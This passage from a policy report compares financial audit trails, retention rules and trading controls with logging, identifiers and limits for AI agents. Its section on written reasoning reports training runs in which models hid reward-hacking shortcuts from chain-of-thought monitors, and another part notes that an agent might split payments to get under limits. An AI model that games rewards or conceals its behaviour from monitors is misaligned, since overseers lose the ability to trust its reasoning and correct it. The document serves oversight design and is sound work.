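| 10,000 short entries | 20 MB | 3.7 GB | 44 GB |
| 10,000 full traces | 2 GB | 366 GB | 4.4 TB |
| A billion short entries | 2 TB | 366 TB | 4.4 PB |
| A billion full traces | 200 TB | 37 PB | 438 PB |

At two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly the price of ordinary cloud storage, keeping six years of full traces would cost the company with 10,000 payments a day about $90 a month. The developer would pay about $105 million a year, compared with about $9 million if it kept them for six months. Compression would reduce these figures and backup copies would raise them. If the agent worked from screenshots and each payment involved fifty of them at half a megabyte each, its full trace would be more than a hundred times larger. Even then, the company with 10,000 payments a day would pay only about $11,000 a month to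 keep six years of traces.

Cost is a poor argument against keeping short log entries for years. It is a better argument against making the largest developers keep everything, though privacy is a stronger one.

Technology companies already run internal dashboards on logs and other automatic measurements to find faults and meet security requirements. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025), from the AI Disclosures Project, argues that regulators could build on these records instead of inventing new ones, which would save money. But companies design such logs to keep a service running, so a log that helps an engineer see why a payment request took nine seconds may not record who approved the payment.

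### How the duties compare with a broker's

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much shorter than the three or six years for which a broker-dealer must keep most records. A woman who is turned down for a job in January might learn in September that the employer's screening tool may have marked down applicants with career gaps. By then the employer may have deleted the log of her application. She could argue that six months was too short for a hiring tool, because the Act also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, but that would not recover a deleted log.

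The rules for brokers are also stricter about tampering. Rule 17a-4 requires either storage that nobody can alter or an audit trail of every change, while Article 12 requires neither. The Act does require high-risk systems to resist interference by outsiders, but in an investigation the person with the most reason to change a log may work for the company.

A well-known technical remedy for tampering is to include in each log entry a short code, called a hash, which a program calculates from the contents of the previous entry. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator could get around this by recalculating every later hash, so the company would also need to send the latest hash to an outside body each day. Anyone hiding a change would then have to alter that copy too. This method reveals changes to existing entries, but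 not actions by the agent that the system never logged.

The AI Act also gives officials less routine access to records than US securities rules do. SEC examiners can ask a broker for records in a routine examination, and the broker must produce electronic ones immediately. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a provider must give national authorities access to logs under its control if they make a "reasoned request". The authorities need not prove wrongdoing, but the Act doesn't establish regular examinations in which they would read logs. It also doesn't require cloud companies that store the logs to promise access, as Rule 17a-4 does for brokers' records.

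Like the rules for brokers, the Act makes a missing record an offence in itself. A provider or deployer that fails to keep its logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Privacy and the courts

Logs of AI systems can be far more personal than a broker's trading records. A broker's records might show that a customer sold 200 shares on a Tuesday, while a chatbot's full logs might show that he was also asking about a divorce and a lump in his neck. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organizations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires.

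The AI Act is written to allow for these rules. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, and Articles 19 and 26 both mention data protection in particular. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for deciding when to delete logs. A company that wants to keep logs containing personal data for six years would need a further reason, such as a financial law that requires it or a lawsuit in progress, and the chance that they will be useful later would probably not be enough.

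Courts, however, can require companies to keep logs for longer. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises. The ongoing duty to preserve logs ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

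The publishers wanted evidence of copying, which had nothing to do with AI safety. Any long-lived archive of AI conversations will attract similar requests from litigants, police forces and divorce lawyers, whatever the purpose of the law that created it. It will also attract thieves. But if companies delete everything quickly, nobody can investigate harms that take years to discover.

As a compromise, a company could keep short entries, with names replaced by codes, for several years and delete full traces after six months. Officials could order it to preserve the traces connected with a suspected incident. The company might also keep a random 1% of traces for longer, so that researchers could look for slow-building problems such as bias. For the developer with a billion tasks a day, that sample would amount to 4.4 petabytes over six years, compared with 438 for all traces. The sample would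 help little with rare events, because it would probably miss the relevant traces.

### The model's written reasoning as a record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The furniture maker's agent, for example, might note there that the account number on the invoice differs from last month's. This text comes closer than any other part of the log to explaining why the agent acted as it did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that monitoring this reasoning has proved effective for detecting misbehavior, but warns that changes in training, data or scale could make it less effective.

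In October 2026, Google reported an example of that fragility. Developers often train a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes the model learns to get a good score by a shortcut, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes. This is called reward hacking. In one training run, a penalty meant for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

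The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, with words associated with hacking appearing 61% less often in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. An examiner who looked only for suspicious words would have concluded that the model's behavior was improving when it was getting worse.

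In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But the run with the penalty was small and did not produce a production model. At the end of it, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become a worse record but was still of some use. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

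Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic made the same mistake as Google ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that these incidents make it harder to judge how current models behave, since misleading reasoning could make deliberate misconduct look like an accident. The problem could also pass to later models if Anthropic used text from these ones to start training them. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on monitoring this reasoning, which limits the damage to the report's conclusions.

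Something similar happened when bankers moved their business messages to WhatsApp. In both cases, someone monitored one channel, evidence of misconduct there led to penalties, and the channel became less informative while the misconduct continued.

Investigators could recover some of the bankers' texts from their phones, but when a model takes a shortcut that doesn't appear in its written output, there may be no other written record to find. The cause of the shortcut lies in the model's internal numerical activity, which researchers can only partly interpret. The bankers also knew the policy and chose to ignore it, whereas training could produce the change in Google's model without any decision to conceal something.

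Fining a bank for missing messages gives it a reason to capture them next time, but penalizing a model whenever its reasoning looks incomplete might only teach it to write more convincing reasoning. It is safer to leave the reasoning out of the scoring and look for shortcuts in what the model did. AI developers have an advantage over the SEC because they can repeat the experiment. Google could compare runs with and without the reasoning in view, but nobody could rerun three years at JPMorgan without its compliance department.

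Even reasoning that no one has penalized may be incomplete. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was very good at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not yet exist. Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* carried a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

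A logging rule could still require developers to keep the model's written reasoning from serious incidents, along with the tool calls and outcomes that investigators need to check it against. The rule should also require developers to record whether any reward or penalty in training depended on such reasoning, because without that record an examiner could not know how far to trust the text. This information would fit easily into a register of training runs.

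## The Consolidated Audit Trail and the tracing of AI agents

At about 2:40 p.m. on May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged. The Dow Jones index fell to almost 1,000 points down on the day, then recovered much of the loss within about twenty minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded for a penny. In *American Securities Association versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, federal appeals judge Brasher (2025) cites an estimate that this "flash crash" destroyed nearly $1 trillion in market value in minutes.

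Brokers had kept order memoranda and exchanges had kept trading records, but the SEC and the derivatives regulator did not publish their full findings until September 30, almost five months later. They spent some of that time on analysis and some on collecting and matching the records. An order that passed through two brokers and three exchanges left five sets of records, often in different formats and under different reference numbers. Investigators face a similar problem when an AI agent's task passes through several companies, each with its own log.

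### From separate records to one database

For decades, officials who wanted trading data sent brokers a blue form. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), these "blue sheets" became electronic in the late 1980s and are still in use, but they cover only completed trades. Separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options followed legal settlements in 1996 and 2000. The SEC describes combining all these sources as slow, complex and prone to error.

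Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single audit trail for the whole market. It adopted the proposal in July 2012 as Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the system together. The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, records every order in US-listed stocks and options, and in some shares that trade outside the exchanges. It also records what happens to each order afterwards.

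The CAT doesn't cover futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, because they fall under the derivatives regulator. The official report on the flash crash gave a central role to one fund's sale of $4.1 billion of stock index futures. Even a perfect CAT would therefore have left out the order that investigators considered most important.

### Following one order

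Suppose a nurse uses her broker's app to order 1,000 shares. The exchange finds sellers for 600, and she cancels the rest. Simplified, the reports to the CAT would look something like this.

| Time | Who reports | Event | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.110 | Broker | Receives the order for 1,000 shares | A-17 |
| 10:15:02.140 | Broker | Sends the order to the exchange | A-17, sent as R-52 |
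| 10:15:02.125 | Exchange | Receives the order | R-52, now X-903 |
| 10:15:02.126 | Exchange | Executes 600 shares | X-903 |
| 10:15:09.400 | Exchange | Cancels the remaining 400 | X-903 |

If their clocks disagree slightly, an exchange can appear to have received an order 15 milliseconds before the broker sent it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes clock rules that the SEC proposed in November. Firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, check them before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. Clocks used only for events that people record by hand could be off by up to a second. Two clocks that meet the 50-millisecond limit can still differ by a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a trading program to send and cancel many orders.

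The CAT therefore uses references to link the reports. R-52 appears in both the broker's report and the exchange's, so software can join A-17 to X-903 and give the sequence a single CAT number. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". It also works when a broker splits a large order or combines several small ones, as long as each firm reports both the reference it received and the one it assigned.

If the broker typed R-25 by mistake, the exchange's order would have no parent, and the software would flag it. Under the original timetable, firms had to report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and learned of errors by noon that day. They had until the third morning after the trade to send corrections, and regulators received the corrected data on the fifth morning. The SEC (2026) approved looser processing deadlines in March to save money.

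The database identifies the nurse by a code instead of her name. The code stays the same at every broker she uses, so authorized staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA can look up all her trading together. To find out who she is, they must ask a broker.

The SEC says regulators use the CAT's order data to investigate spoofing and layering, in which traders place orders they don't mean to complete, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose a trader places large buy orders through three brokers, waits for the price to rise, sells through a fourth broker and cancels the buy orders. The CAT would show the sale and the cancelled orders under the same customer code, whereas blue sheets would show only an ordinary sale.

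SEC staff also used the CAT for their report on the wild trading in shares of the retailer GameStop in January 2021. They could count the accounts involved, which reached almost 900,000 in one day. The report still took until October, longer than the flash crash report, so having the data in one place didn't remove every cause of delay.

### Twelve years and half a billion dollars

The SEC approved the exchanges' detailed plan in November 2016, and the CAT began operating in 2020. The exchanges declared it fully in place in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule. The figures below come from Brasher's opinion and the SEC's concept release.

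| | 2016 estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Cost to run, per year | $36.5–55 million | Nearly $200 million in 2023; budgets of $248 million for 2025 and $156 million for 2026 |
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion (58 billion per trading day) | 154 trillion in 2024 (about 611 billion per trading day) |

Much of the extra volume came from options, where trading programs constantly update their prices. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. In 2023 the CAT took in 116 trillion records at a running cost of roughly $1.70 per million, while the 2016 plan implied about $3.80. Each record was therefore cheaper than expected. Running costs exceeded the plan because there were more records, which makes that overrun easier to excuse than the building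 costs.

The CAT's governance probably made its costs harder to control. Each exchange had a vote on the committee that ran the system, and brokers had none. FINRA complained that four groups of exchanges, each under common ownership, held 21 of the 27 votes. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that divided the CAT's cost for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. But the SEC let exchanges pass their third on to brokers, who could then have ended up paying the full cost.

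The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued over the formula. In July 2025 the appeals court threw it out. It found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass on all of their costs, and that the SEC had relied on its 2016 economic analysis even though it knew the real costs were several times higher. The court did not decide whether the CAT itself was lawful.

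The SEC approved a revised formula in March 2026, and the same two parties sued again. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supported them. To cut costs, the SEC had let the exchanges scale back some of the CAT's requirements in September 2025. Its March 2026 changes capped spending and let the exchanges delete data older than three years. The SEC expected the March changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget.

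Critics also objected to the amount of personal information in the database. The 2016 plan called for customers' names, addresses, birth dates, account numbers and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped the most sensitive of these in 2020. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names and addresses for Americans, and in January 2026 it removed the remaining personal details and let the exchanges delete those already collected.

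The American Securities Association has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In July 2026, the association cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof of the danger (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*). The leak involved case files, not trading data, but it is still relevant to how much data the SEC should hold.

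In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked the public which regulatory tasks need the CAT and whether something else should replace it. On November 20 it proposed to repeal Rule 613, run the system itself and pay for it with money from Congress, while still collecting substantially the same trade data. FINRA, Citadel, two large exchange groups and the brokers' main trade association had supported funding from Congress, according to Legis1. The SEC is taking comments on the proposal until January 25, 2027, and the exchanges still run the CAT.

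### Identifiers and registration for agents

An AI agent's task can involve as many companies as a share order does. One company may sell the agent, another may supply the model, and a third may rent out the computers it runs on. The agent may then use a search engine, a booking site and a payment service, or negotiate with another company's agent. Each company may keep a good log and still be unable to tell which of its entries belong to the same task.

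Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for this purpose in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would attach it to an instance of a system, such as one chat session, because millions of people may be using the same model at once. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. They argue that the case for identifiers is strongest where an agent could have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting people.

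Another 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents*, discusses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Because some people will run agents on their own machines, where no AI company can keep a log, the paper also considers what the providers of computing power and online services could record. It warns that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the information.

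An identifier is of little use to an injured person unless it leads to someone who can be held responsible. Hadfield proposes a public register of agents, modeled on the registration of corporations. A customer can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders because the company has registered an address for legal papers. An agent's entry could likewise name the person or business responsible for what it does. Private registers could work between their own members, but Hadfield argues that only a public one would work for outsiders whom an agent harms.

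Hadfield's proposal would require businesses to check that an agent's registration was valid before dealing with the agent, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. If officials revoked the registration, law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with the agent, and it would lose most of its economic value. Hadfield calls this a kind of "off-switch", but it wouldn't stop the program from running, and a criminal's agent could still deal with other criminals.

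The duty to check matters because agents have no equivalent of the exchange. An investor's order normally reaches a US exchange through a registered broker, which gives the SEC an obvious place to require a report. An agent can use most of the internet without passing through any such checkpoint. Hadfield's rule would create many small checkpoints, but an agent that logs in with its user's password may look just like the user. A small hotel would struggle to tell them apart, so the law would probably have to make whoever runs an agent mainly responsible for identifying it.

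Checking could also create a privacy problem, because if every business contacted the register each time it dealt with an agent, the register would build up a record of who was dealing with whom. Agents could instead carry digitally signed certificates that businesses could check without contacting the register, but businesses might then keep accepting a revoked agent until its certificate expired. Certificates that lasted a few hours would be a reasonable compromise for most purposes, though perhaps not for large payments.

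### Following one agent's task

Suppose a school secretary asks an agent run by a startup to book a coach for a class trip and gives it a list of thirty pupils, including their allergies. A month later, a parent finds the list on a public website. If every company passed along a shared task number, investigators could assemble a record like this.

| Company | What it did | Reference |
|---|---|---|
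| Startup | Accepted the secretary's request and the list | Creates T-40 |
| Cloud host | Ran the startup's software | T-40 |
| Model developer | Ran the model that planned the task | T-40 |
| Search engine | Returned the address of a price-comparison site | T-40 |
| Comparison site | Received the trip details and the list | T-40, now Q-8 |
| Coach company | Accepted the booking | Q-8, now B-3 |
| Payment company | Paid the deposit | T-40 and B-3 |

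The record works like the nurse's order. T-40 connects the school to the comparison site, and Q-8 connects the site to the coach company. An investigator could see that the comparison site received the list of allergies and could ask whether it passed the list on. They could use the agent's identifier and the public register to find the startup's legal address. They would need the startup's detailed log of the task to find out why the agent attached the list.

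The basic technology already exists. Engineers often attach a number to a request as it passes between computers, so that they can find where it went wrong. In 2020 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published Trace Context, a standard for passing these numbers between systems. But a company that receives a number may start a new one, and if it doesn't record the connection between the two, the request can't be traced past that point. Under the CAT, the company would have to fix that as a reporting error.

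Agents' actions are much harder to put into a standard form than share orders. Almost any order can be described by a security, a quantity, a price and a few conditions, and only a handful of things can happen to it. An agent might rewrite a computer program, negotiate a lease or comfort a customer. A standard could cover details such as the time, the agent, the tool, the recipient and the previous reference, but not what the action meant. For example, "Sent a file to a comparison site" describes both the leak of the allergy list and a harmless request for a quote.

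Every firm reports orders and cancellations to the CAT in the same way, so an official can search it for large orders cancelled within a second. Nobody could write an equally simple search for AI agents that disclosed something they shouldn't have. Another AI model could read the logs for such disclosures, but it would make mistakes and need access to the private content.

### One database or many logs

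Cost is a weaker objection to a central database for agents than the CAT's history suggests, provided that the database holds only short entries. If the developer with a billion tasks a day from the discussion of AI logs recorded twenty entries per task, it would produce 7.3 trillion entries a year. At the CAT's 2023 running cost per record, those entries would cost about $12 million a year. This figure excludes the cost of building the database and assumes that agents' entries would be as uniform as orders. Full traces would cost far more, and a central database would also need to hold every other company's traces.

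Security is a better reason to leave the content with the companies. Someone who broke into a central archive of full traces could read medical questions, legal problems and business plans from thousands of companies. Company-held logs can also leak, and a small startup may protect them badly, but one theft would usually expose only one company's users. A company that holds its own logs has more opportunity to alter them, though sending daily hashes of the logs to an outside body would reduce that risk.

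Company-held logs are slower to use, because an investigator may have to discover the companies one at a time. In the school's case, the investigator might learn about the comparison site only when the startup replied, and about the coach company only when the comparison site replied. If six companies in a chain each took five working days to reply, collecting the records would take six weeks. A company that deletes its logs after thirty days might have none left when the request arrived. With a central list of the companies involved, the investigator could write to all of them on the same day and have the records within a week.

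The best arrangement is probably a small central index, with the detailed logs left at the companies. For each step of a task, the index would hold the time, the agent's identifier, the company and the references that link it to other steps. Companies would keep the content for a fixed period and produce it quickly when an official gave a specific reason. The CAT has moved toward this design by removing names from the central database and leaving them with brokers. An index without names can still do harm, because a list of someone's dealings with a clinic and a divorce lawyer can reveal private facts about them.

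Even a small index shouldn't cover everything agents do. Chan and colleagues emphasize agents with large effects, which suggests starting with large payments, contracts and changes to important computer systems, and leaving out minor actions such as restaurant bookings. The law should also settle who pays for the index and who controls spending before anyone builds it, since the exchanges and brokers were still in court over those questions about the CAT fourteen years after Rule 613. A well-run index would still mainly help investigators after the event. The CAT's original timetable gave firms until the next morning to report a trade, so a broker that wants to stop a faulty trading program needs controls in its own systems.

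## Knight Capital and the rules for automated systems in finance

On August 1, 2012, software at the brokerage Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that nobody had asked for. This went on for about 45 minutes because Knight had no control that could stop the software from sending so many orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

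### How the software failed

Knight's order router received customers' orders, called "parent" orders, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until each parent was filled. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares traded and stop the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent was filled.

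In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start on August 1. It meant to replace Power Peg with new code, which reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the same flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

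At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's internal systems began sending automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent staff 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the eighth server sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router never received this information. The router turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

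Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The trades went into an account that held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

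Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others and would have to buy those shares back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

### The rule Knight broke

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would put a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate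 other orders. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely on a customer's assurances.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work and document the review. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The broker keeps the certificates, the reviews and a written description of the controls among its books and records.

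Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades were collecting, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost at once. The firm relied instead on a monitoring screen that sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

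Knight had tried to follow the rule. Its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that problem but did not look for other ways its systems could send bad orders. The written description of its controls was still incomplete when the chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012.

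The certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error. All of them believed that Knight complied with the rule.

The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost, without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and how it developed software, and it could not dismiss the consultant without the agency's approval.

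The SEC estimates that 500 brokers each spend about 160 hours a year complying with the rule, plus $20,500 on outside hardware and software, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. The total for the industry is about $46 million a year, a tenth of Knight's loss.

### Europe's more detailed version

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) sets out the European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, which cover nearly every step at which Knight went wrong.

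| What happened at Knight | What the EU rules require |
|---|---|
| A technician missed a server and nobody checked | A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live |
| The router repeated orders without limit | The system switches off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on |
| Warnings sat in unread emails | Monitoring systems produce alerts within five seconds |
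| Staff tried to repair the router while it traded | The firm can cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately |
| Reviews overlooked the router | The firm assesses all its trading systems every year, and senior management approves the report |

The regulation's "kill functionality", which cancels all unfilled orders, would not have been enough for Knight, because Power Peg would have kept sending new ones. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down the trading program itself without disrupting the market.

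Before a new program goes live, firms must test it away from the live market and set limits on its trading. Each year, they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They must also record every material change to the software, including who made it, who approved it and when. With such a record, Knight's staff might have checked the recent update first.

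Detailed rules have not made every firm's controls reliable. After a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators reviewed how firms block bad orders. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes their practices as "often divergent and not always robust."

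The briefing, which is not binding, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns a trader, who can override it. A trader must not be able to override a hard block or get around it by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting trading programs that use AI after retraining them, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so Article 12's logging duties do not apply to it, but the trading rules apply whether or not a program uses AI.

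### What happened to the US guidance on bank models

US bank regulators dealt with automated systems through guidance on models, the statistical tools that banks use to estimate quantities such as loan losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance in April 2011, and it became known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, describes it as the baseline for banks' model inventories and validation for fifteen years.

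Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. Under SR 11-7, the bank would list the model in an inventory, with its purpose and owner. Someone who had not built the model would then check its assumptions and data, a step called independent validation. Once the model was in use, the bank would keep comparing its predictions with actual defaults. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank would have to find out why.

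On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They also withdrew related documents on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and governance, but the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

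The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these systems remain subject to oversight because banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. But those duties are much less specific. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the details themselves.

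There is a reasonable case for treating agents separately, because validation under SR 11-7 mostly meant checking estimates against results, and an agent that pays invoices takes actions. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, another vendor's blog post, argues that a bank needs to know whether such actions are authorized, reversible and bounded. A bank could measure how often its agent reads an invoice correctly and still not know how much money the agent could send to the wrong account before anyone noticed.

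By June 2026, examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. The framework starts with what a system may do and what would happen if it failed. In an example from the OCC (2026), a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

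This is a better starting point for agents than SR 11-7, but according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The Market Access Rule requires automatic limits on a broker's orders, but neither the framework nor SR 26-2 requires a bank to put such a limit on an agent's payments.

### What an examiner could have found

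Knight's records were good enough for the SEC to reconstruct the accident in detail, including a code change made seven years earlier. But the SEC published its findings more than fourteen months after the accident. To catch the missing code in time, an examiner would have had to check that particular server in the few days between the update and August 1.

People at Knight had a chance to prevent the losses before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a check by a second technician or a procedure for acting on the emails could have averted the accident. Once trading began, people were too slow to prevent large losses. Even if they had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming these built up at the average rate. Only an automatic limit could have stopped the router within seconds.

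Examinations can still help to make sure that such a limit exists. Examiners depend on the firm's software to stop a failure that does its damage in 45 minutes, but they can find a weakness that lasts for a year. Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to its order system, and an examiner who visited in the spring of 2012 could have discovered this by asking for a demonstration. The written description of the controls was also visibly incomplete.

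### Which AI actions can have a limit

A trading limit works because software can compare an order with a number. Some of the things AI systems do can have similar limits.

| Action | What software can check | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Amount per payment, per day and across all of a company's agents | A small payment to a thief |
| Using files, accounts and tools | Whether each one is on the agent's approved list | Misuse of something on the list |
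| Using computing power | Number of chips and hours for each job | Harmful work that needs little computing |
| Sending data out of the company | Gigabytes per day | A stolen password |

The limits on computing power and data would be particularly useful inside a frontier developer. The software that assigns chips could block any large training run that lacks an approved entry in the company's register. A cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of a large model, because its files are so large.

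Access rights are a list instead of a number, but software can check a list just as easily. In the earlier school trip example, an agent sent pupils' allergies to a price-comparison site. If the school had allowed the agent to send that file only to the coach company, the software would have blocked the transfer. A spending limit of €5,000 would not have stopped the furniture maker's agent from paying the forged invoice for €4,200, though it would have limited the loss from a larger forgery.

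Knight's accident also shows that these limits need to cover the total of all actions, because the 212 small orders each looked harmless on their own. A company running 1,000 agents, each with a daily limit of €5,000, could still lose €5 million in a day. An agent that cannot make a €12,000 payment might also split it into three, just as ESMA warns that traders might split orders.

The limit should also be enforced outside the model. Telling an agent not to spend more than €5,000 is at best a soft block, because the agent may misunderstand or ignore the instruction. The payment system should reject any transaction over the limit, and the agent should not be able to change that limit. Companies should also delete permissions their agents no longer need, because an old password can do as much damage as old code.

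Stopping an agent can do damage too. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new system, switching it off could leave some appointments in neither system. Going back to an earlier version isn't necessarily safe, as Knight's staff found when they removed the new code. Companies would need to decide in advance what an agent may finish before it stops and who takes over, and then practice the procedure.

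Most of the harmful things an AI system can do have no such threshold, because no quantity separates them from harmless work. A system might need only a few lines of text to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, mislead a customer about a loan or put a hidden flaw in a program.

Developers can use a second AI model, called a classifier, to score each message for danger and block those above a set score. This works like a trading limit, except that the score only estimates the danger, whereas a broker can calculate the size of a position from its trades. If a classifier wrongly blocked one harmless task in a thousand, a developer handling a billion tasks a day would block about a million harmless ones. Raising the cut-off would reduce these errors but let through more of the dangerous messages. Classifiers are still worth having, but an examiner would need to measure how often they fail,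 not just confirm that they are switched on.

### What an executive could certify

The chief executive of an AI developer could not truthfully certify that a model is safe or will never deceive anyone, because nobody knows how to establish either. If a law demanded such a promise, executives would deliberately word their statements to be about "processes" instead.

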